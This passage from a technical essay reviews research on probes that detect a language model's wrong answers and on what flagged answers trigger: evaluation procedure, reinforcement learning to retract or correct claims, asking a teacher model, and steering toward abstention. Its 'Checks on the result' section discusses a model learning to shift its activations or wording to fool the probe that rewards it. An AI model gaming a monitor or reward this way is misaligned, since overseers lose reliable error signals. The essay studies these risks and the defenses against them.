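How much this matters to an operator depends on how success rates vary across questions. In Bulut's mathematics data, the model solved most problems nearly every time, and the success rate of the other attempts at a problem predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUROC of 0.981. A detector that only recognizes difficult problems could do very well there. If a model got every question right half the time, the same kind of detector would be useless. Withholding answers can help most on questions like these,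 as the previous section showed, so a high pooled AUROC may be a poor measure of a detector's value on them.

### A test procedure

A tester should begin by having the model answer each question several times, with the same settings it will have in use. Easy questions need many more attempts to produce both correct and wrong answers. With eight attempts, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 57% chance of producing both, but one that it gets right 98% of the time has only a 15% chance.

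Each attempt also needs enough tokens to finish. When Kirin limited answers to school mathematics problems to 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be graded were correct. A probe trained on answers written under the lower limit would partly have learned to predict which ones would be cut off.

The answers to a question should all go into the same set, either training or test. If they are split between the two, the probe can use what it learned in training about how the model did on that question. Kirin reports that a mistake of this kind inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. Near-duplicate questions should also stay in the same set, as should answers that share a distinctive item, such as an invented catalog number.

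The baseline should include a classifier trained on the question's text and, if possible, a probe that reads the activations at the end of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a further control, predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations for the same question. If the other model's activations predict correctness just as well, the probe probably isn't reading anything specific to the model that answers.

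Scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same question gives a useful estimate of what difficulty alone can achieve, but only for pooled AUROC. Suppose six of ten attempts at a question are correct. Each correct attempt scores 5/9, because five of the other nine are correct, and each wrong attempt scores 6/9, so every wrong attempt ranks above every correct one. The same happens for any question with both correct and wrong attempts, so the within-question AUROC is always 0, whereas a score with no information about the attempt would get 0.5.

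Next, the tester adds the output probabilities and the text of the answer to the baseline, and then the activations, using the same split each time. The increase in AUROC at the last step is what the activations contribute. Compressing the activations together with the other features can exaggerate this increase. Kirin at first did this with 24,576 activation values and a handful of simpler features, and the simpler features nearly disappeared (they kept 0.011% of the weight in one dataset). The "combined" predictor was then just the activation probe, so its lead over the baseline didn't come from combining the features. Compressing the activations alone and adding the other features afterwards avoids this problem.

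The within-question AUROC comes from comparing correct and wrong answers to the same question. The tester should report how many questions contributed and how they were weighted. Counting every pair equally gives more weight to questions with many correct and many wrong answers. In Bulut's test, this weighting changed the result only from 0.496 to 0.515, but the difference could be larger when a few questions supply most of the pairs.

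Finally, the confidence intervals have to account for similarities between answers to the same question. If the model gets a question wrong eight times out of eight and the detector gives all eight answers the same score, they provide about as much information as one answer. The usual method is a bootstrap that draws questions at random, with replacement, and keeps all the answers to each one drawn. The tester recalculates the AUROC, repeats this a thousand times or more, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. A question drawn twice has to count twice. Miglani and colleagues used a bootstrap that merged repeated draws, which is one reason they don't claim statistical significance.

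## Using the detector to produce correct answers

A filter can only remove answers, so the detector's flag has to trigger another step that produces a new correct one. The options for this step differ mainly in where they get the missing information.

| What the flag triggers | Source of new information | What the user can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | None | A warning in place of a false claim |
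| Correction by the same model | Facts the model has stored but didn't use | A true claim |
| New attempts, then a choice | Other answers the same model sometimes gives | A correct answer, if one turns up and the system picks it |
| Search | Documents outside the model | A correct answer, if the documents contain it |
| A question to the user or an expert | A person | A missing detail, or the answer itself |
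| A stronger model | What the other model has learned | A correct answer, if the other model knows it |

Any of these can also spoil an answer that was right. Suppose a share $q$ of the flagged answers is wrong, and the new step corrects a share $g$ of those but spoils a share $h$ of the correct ones. The number of correct answers then rises when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,h$$

In the opening example, the detector flagged 42 answers, of which 12 were correct. If a stronger model answers all 42 questions instead, the total number of correct answers rises only if it gets more than 12 of them right. Flagged questions tend to be hard, so the stronger model's average accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy on them.

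Improving on abstention can be harder than improving on the original answer. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a replacement has to be more than 75% likely to be correct to be worth giving. If the stronger model gets 21 of the 42 flagged questions right, the user has 9 more correct answers than the original model gave, but an operator facing that penalty should still withhold all 42.

### Training a model to retract and correct

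In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to deal with its own flagged claims. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

A model can correct its own error only if it has the right fact somewhere and failed to use it. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter article on the same work, suggests three reasons this might happen. The model may not be treating the task as factual recall, since it also has to make things up when it writes fiction. Its training may have rewarded fluent guesses. Or it may check facts in a part of the network that has little influence on what it writes. These are hypotheses, and a model whose activations reveal an error still may not know the right answer.

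Prasad and colleagues began with the LongFact++ prompts from Obeso and colleagues, which ask for long, detailed answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's responses, about 65 in each, and checked them by web search. Of roughly five million claims, it found support for 65%, labeled 23% unsupported and couldn't settle the rest.

Two probes were trained to reproduce this work from Gemma's activations. The localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends. The classification probe uses the activations across the claim to estimate the probability that it is false. Its AUROC was 0.94 on claims whose boundaries Gemini had marked. The system acts on any claim to which the classification probe assigns a probability of at least 0.7.

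When that happens, Gemma receives the flagged claim in a separate prompt that presents the text as a student's work. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then writes a short continuation that does so. Gemini judged that, before training, only 14.7% of Gemma's attempted corrections of false claims resolved the error without adding a new one, while 69.4% of its retractions succeeded. A correction has to supply a true detail as well as withdraw the false one.

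Two more probes learned to grade these attempts, one for corrections and one for retractions, again from Gemini's labels. Their scores became the reward for reinforcement learning. Leaving aside some limits on very high and low scores, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{correct}} = p_{\text{fixed}}, \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(p_{\text{retracted}} - \lambda)$$

Here $p_{\text{fixed}}$ and $p_{\text{retracted}}$ are the probes' estimates of the probability that the attempted correction or retraction succeeded. When $\lambda$ is zero, a model that is certain to retract properly should attempt a correction only if the correction has more than a 65% chance of success. Training raised $\lambda$ whenever more than 40% of the attempts were retractions, which made corrections worth trying at a lower chance of success. Vague continuations scored zero, and unreadable ones lost points.

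For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 continuations, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Computing the rewards for the first 300 of the 360 updates cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that doing the same job with Gemini would have cost $344,000 in search fees alone.

In use, the trained model again writes 32 continuations for each flagged claim. The system selects the action that appears in most of them and keeps the highest-scoring continuation with that action. It inserts this continuation, which usually begins with words like "actually, let me check that", into the response, and the model continues writing from there.

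### What the 58% reduction consists of

The full system reduced false claims by 58% on 999 test prompts. The counts below are averages over three runs, calculated from the detailed results.

| System | False claims per response | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no insertions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with insertions | 9.6 | 35 points |
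| The same, after crediting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points come from the model making fewer false claims after training, even without interruptions. The 35 points are false claims that the model no longer writes once retractions and corrections appear in its text. The model may avoid building on an earlier mistake, or the interruptions may make it more careful in general. Goodfire reports that the original model achieved 24.9 points in the same way, so most of this effect doesn't require training. It isn't clear how much of it depends on the detector finding real errors, since any interruption that expresses doubt might make a model more careful.

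Only the last 13 points come from dealing with claims the model actually made. The system resolved about 3.1 false claims per response, but it also retracted or changed about 0.9 true ones. Prasad and colleagues count each of these as a new hallucination.

A separate breakdown covers the 9.6 false claims per response that the model still wrote. The detector caught 56% of them. According to Gemini, the model corrected 22% of the caught claims, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Per 100 false claims, that makes:

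| Outcome | False claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 12 |
| Retracted | 20 |
| Caught but mishandled | 24 |
| Missed by the detector | 44 |

The model replaces about one false claim in eight with a true one. Most of the improvement comes from the model omitting or retracting claims.

### Whether true claims increased

Training also changed what happens to true claims the detector wrongly flags. The next table shows the outcomes for 100 flagged claims, with insertions in the running text.

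| Per 100 flagged claims | Original model, one attempt | Trained model, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| False, corrected | 5 | 19 |
| False, retracted | 13 | 31 |
| False, mishandled | 69 | 36 |
| True, retracted or changed | 8 | 14 |
| True, left standing | 5 | 0 |

The original model spoiled more true claims than it corrected false ones. The trained model corrected 19 and spoiled 14, so it narrowly meets the condition at the start of this section. But it almost never keeps a flagged claim, even a true one. The published reward rules give points only for retracting and correcting, so they did little to teach the model when the detector was wrong. Rewarding it for keeping true claims might save some of the 14.

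In a rough count from the same results, the number of claims that Gemini did not label false rose from about 46 per response for the original model to 49.5 for the full system, although the total number of claims fell. This is better evidence of a gain in true claims than the 58% figure. But the 49.5 includes claims that Gemini couldn't settle and the 0.9 true claims that the model then took back, and it may include claims made in the corrections themselves.

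Some corrections also replace an invented detail with a general statement rather than a correct detail. In one example, the model had invented a traffic accident on a particular highway to illustrate severe blood loss. It replaced the accident with a statement that the condition typically comes from internal bleeding or dehydration. In another, it replaced an invented 2010 study with a statement that many studies support the link. Gemini graded both as fixed. Both corrections are true and better than the originals, but a reader who wanted a specific example or citation still doesn't have one.

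Retractions also vary in quality. In one example, the model had written that the European Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It retracted this by writing that it wasn't aware of any such decision in 2005 and that the user should check. The Commission blocked the merger in 2019, so the retraction removed the wrong date without giving the right one. In a worse case, the model had invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court case on taxing stock dividends, and its retraction suggested that the case itself didn't exist.

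A wrong retraction can also ruin the rest of the response. In about 3% of responses, the model wrongly retracted the premise of the user's question near the start and then kept contradicting itself. For example, when asked about another real Supreme Court case, it retracted its claim to know the case, continued to describe it, and retracted each description in turn.

### Checks on the result

A model could reduce its false claims just by making fewer claims. Without insertions, the trained model made about as many claims per response as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6). With insertions, it made 59.1, or 7% fewer. This drop is too small to explain the 58% reduction, though it may account for a little of it.

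Training did not noticeably damage the model's other abilities. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In a blind comparison of responses without insertions, Gemini chose the trained model's version 50.9% of the time. That comparison doesn't show whether readers would mind text repeatedly interrupted by corrections.

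The more serious concern is that Gemini labeled the claims and corrections that the probes learned from, then judged the final result with the same prompts and search tool. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of vague correction, the probes will learn to reward it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no figure for how often they agreed with Gemini. An evaluation by a different grader would be more convincing.

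Another worry is that a model trained against a probe will learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects its errors. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model can change the text it writes, but not how the frozen copy represents that text. Separate checks penalize unreadable or off-topic text. They argue that under these conditions, learning to make good corrections was easier than learning to fool the probe. They cite the fact that Gemini's success rates kept rising during training, and that the reward probes selected equally good continuations whether they ran on the frozen model or the trained one. They accept that more training could change this.

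I find the argument about activations persuasive, but a frozen probe can still give high scores to wording that only looks like a good correction. Gemini serves as the independent check on this, but the probe was trained on Gemini's labels.

In a single run, ordinary supervised training on the same labels cut false claims by 39% with insertions, so reinforcement learning accounts for much, but not all, of the 58% reduction.

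### Choosing among several attempts

The reward probes can also help the original Gemma correct false claims, with no further training. Prasad and colleagues had it write up to 256 continuations for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. The share of caught false claims that Gemma corrected rose from about 4% with one attempt to 14% with 256. When they instead chose by Gemma's own written grades of the same continuations, on a scale from 1 to 10, the share reached only 6%.

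Both methods chose from the same candidates, so the difference comes from the grading. This difference also shows that the probes respond to the continuation itself, not only to the difficulty of the claim. Within-question AUROC measures the same ability on first answers rather than corrections.

Selection can't find a correct answer that the model never writes. Selecting from 256 attempts by the original model corrected only 14% of the caught false claims, while the trained model corrected about 17% with one attempt.

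For the remaining claims, the system needs outside information. Prasad and colleagues suggest passing a claim to a more expensive checker when the probe is unsure. At the price they give for Gemini's web search, $35 per thousand requests, one search for each of the 63 claims in a response would cost about $2.20. The detector flags about 11 claims in a response without insertions, and searching only for those would cost about $0.38. However, at that threshold the detector misses about four in ten false claims, so the system would not search for those.

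### Asking a question when the probe signals doubt

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested having a model ask a question when its work is flagged. The system pauses a student model at certain points in a mathematics problem and has it write several questions about its partial solution. A probe uses the student's activations before and after each question to predict how often the student would go on to reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 60% or less, the student asks a teacher model its most promising question and uses the reply to rewrite the step.

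In most tests, the teacher and student were the same model, so the teacher had no information that the student lacked. A question could help only by getting the student to use information it already had.

The probe did find problems that were going wrong. In the best version, which paused only where a separate step-grading model rated the reasoning as doubtful, the student had originally got 51% of the flagged problems wrong. The table compares this version with two simpler ones, showing changes in accuracy in percentage points. The separate averages for wrong and correct answers are calculated from the published groups.

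| When the student asked | Originally wrong | Change on wrong ones | Change on correct ones | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals, no probe | 21% | +6.9 | −2.3 | −0.35 |
| At fixed intervals, if the probe had doubts | 30% | +7.6 | −5.1 | −1.31 |
| At doubtful steps, if the probe had doubts | 51% | +7.4 | −7.4 | +0.22 |

Better targeting barely helped, because the correct answers that the probe flagged were also the easiest to change into wrong ones. Across all problems, flagged or not, accuracy rose by 0.03 points, although many individual answers changed.

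Some of the gains and losses would have occurred if the student had simply tried again without being asked a question. Luo, Dahan and Zhu sorted the problems by the student's earlier attempts, so problems on which every attempt happened to succeed could only get worse on a retry, and problems on which every attempt failed could only improve. But the losses on the most reliable correct answers were large, at 13.8 points in the best version, and a prompt that implies something is wrong may well have led the student to abandon them.

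A few combinations of model and task did better. Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning improved from 90.6% to 93.1% on school mathematics, and Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, improved from 91.2% to 97.0% on competition problems. But Luo, Dahan and Zhu find no consistent shift toward correct answers across models.

Another test paired the small Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that did know more, Qwen3-14B. Asking the teacher at fixed intervals did worse than having the small model answer its own questions, while asking only at doubtful steps gave a slight improvement. These results are disappointing, since the larger model solved 88.5% of the competition problems on its own, compared with 76.5% for the smaller one. The teacher's knowledge can help only if the small model asks about the right thing, so it may be better to hand over the whole problem. These tests cover only mathematics, and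 a person who supplies a missing fact could be more useful than a teacher that comments on a calculation.

### Steering activations toward abstention

A detector reads a direction in the model's activations, and the same kind of direction can be used to change what the model does. In steering, the system adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ while the model is working:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{v}$$

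The strength $a$ sets how far to push the model's activations. Pushing them adds no facts, so the natural aim is to make the model decline when it would otherwise be wrong.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. They built the steering vector from the difference in activations between questions on which the model was more and less confident. Steering toward higher confidence made the model abstain less often, and steering toward lower confidence made it abstain more. This is good evidence that models use an internal sense of confidence when deciding whether to answer. But every question had a correct option, so the experiment shows that steering changes how often the model abstains, not that it produces more correct answers.

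Steering can also make a model abstain when it should answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built vectors from pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as whether a novel is real or invented. Adding these vectors to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it decline more of the questions it should decline, but also more of those it should answer. They measured only whether the model abstained, so we can't tell from their results how many of the lost answers were correct.

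Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separated correct answers from wrong ones. They asked three models 4,000 PopQA questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and compared each model's main answer with five more samples. They counted an error as confident if at least four samples repeated it, and as uncertain if at most two did, provided that no sample was correct. They then steered the models toward "unknown". The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points.

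| Answer before steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |

In Gemma, steering removed about 70 wrong answers in these two groups and lost 5 correct answers out of 644. That is a good tradeoff, but steering removed almost none of the confident errors. In Llama, it removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the confident errors. The steering vector may partly explain this, because most of the "unknown" examples used to build it were questions that the model already declined.

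Steering hardly increased the number of correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions where the main answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, so the model could evidently produce the correct answer. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these in the three models, while a random vector with a comparable side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These differences mean little because there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model. They interpret the changes as nudges to answers that were nearly tied.

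The study mainly tested whether the best direction for detecting a property is also the best for changing it, and for truthfulness it wasn't. When side effects on unrelated text were equal, the best detecting direction shifted the models toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. A good detector ignores variation that doesn't help it separate the two classes, while steering works best along the line that joins their averages. For "unknown", the two directions differed clearly only in Llama. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector's weights will make a good steering vector.

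A detector can still decide when to steer. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, sets the steering strength for each input from the model's activations, because steering every input equally may make a model refuse too often. When Sadeghi and Becker steered only on questions that their probe flagged, more uncertain errors turned into abstentions for the same loss of correct answers. The increase was 25 points instead of 12 in Qwen, but the difference was smaller in Llama (29 instead of 25) and Gemma (17 instead of 15). In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train the effect of steering into the model's weights, so that the system doesn't have to monitor and intervene during use.

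Changing activations can also make hallucinations worse while appearing to work. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied Qwen3.6-27B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits each activation into many separate features. One feature distinguished known from unknown people, places and other entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it had no effect on how appropriately the model refused. Removing 200 features together had a strong effect, far larger than removing 200 random ones.

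Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. On entities the model was supposed to know, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The intervention had made the model invent more, and measuring only how often it refused would not have shown this.
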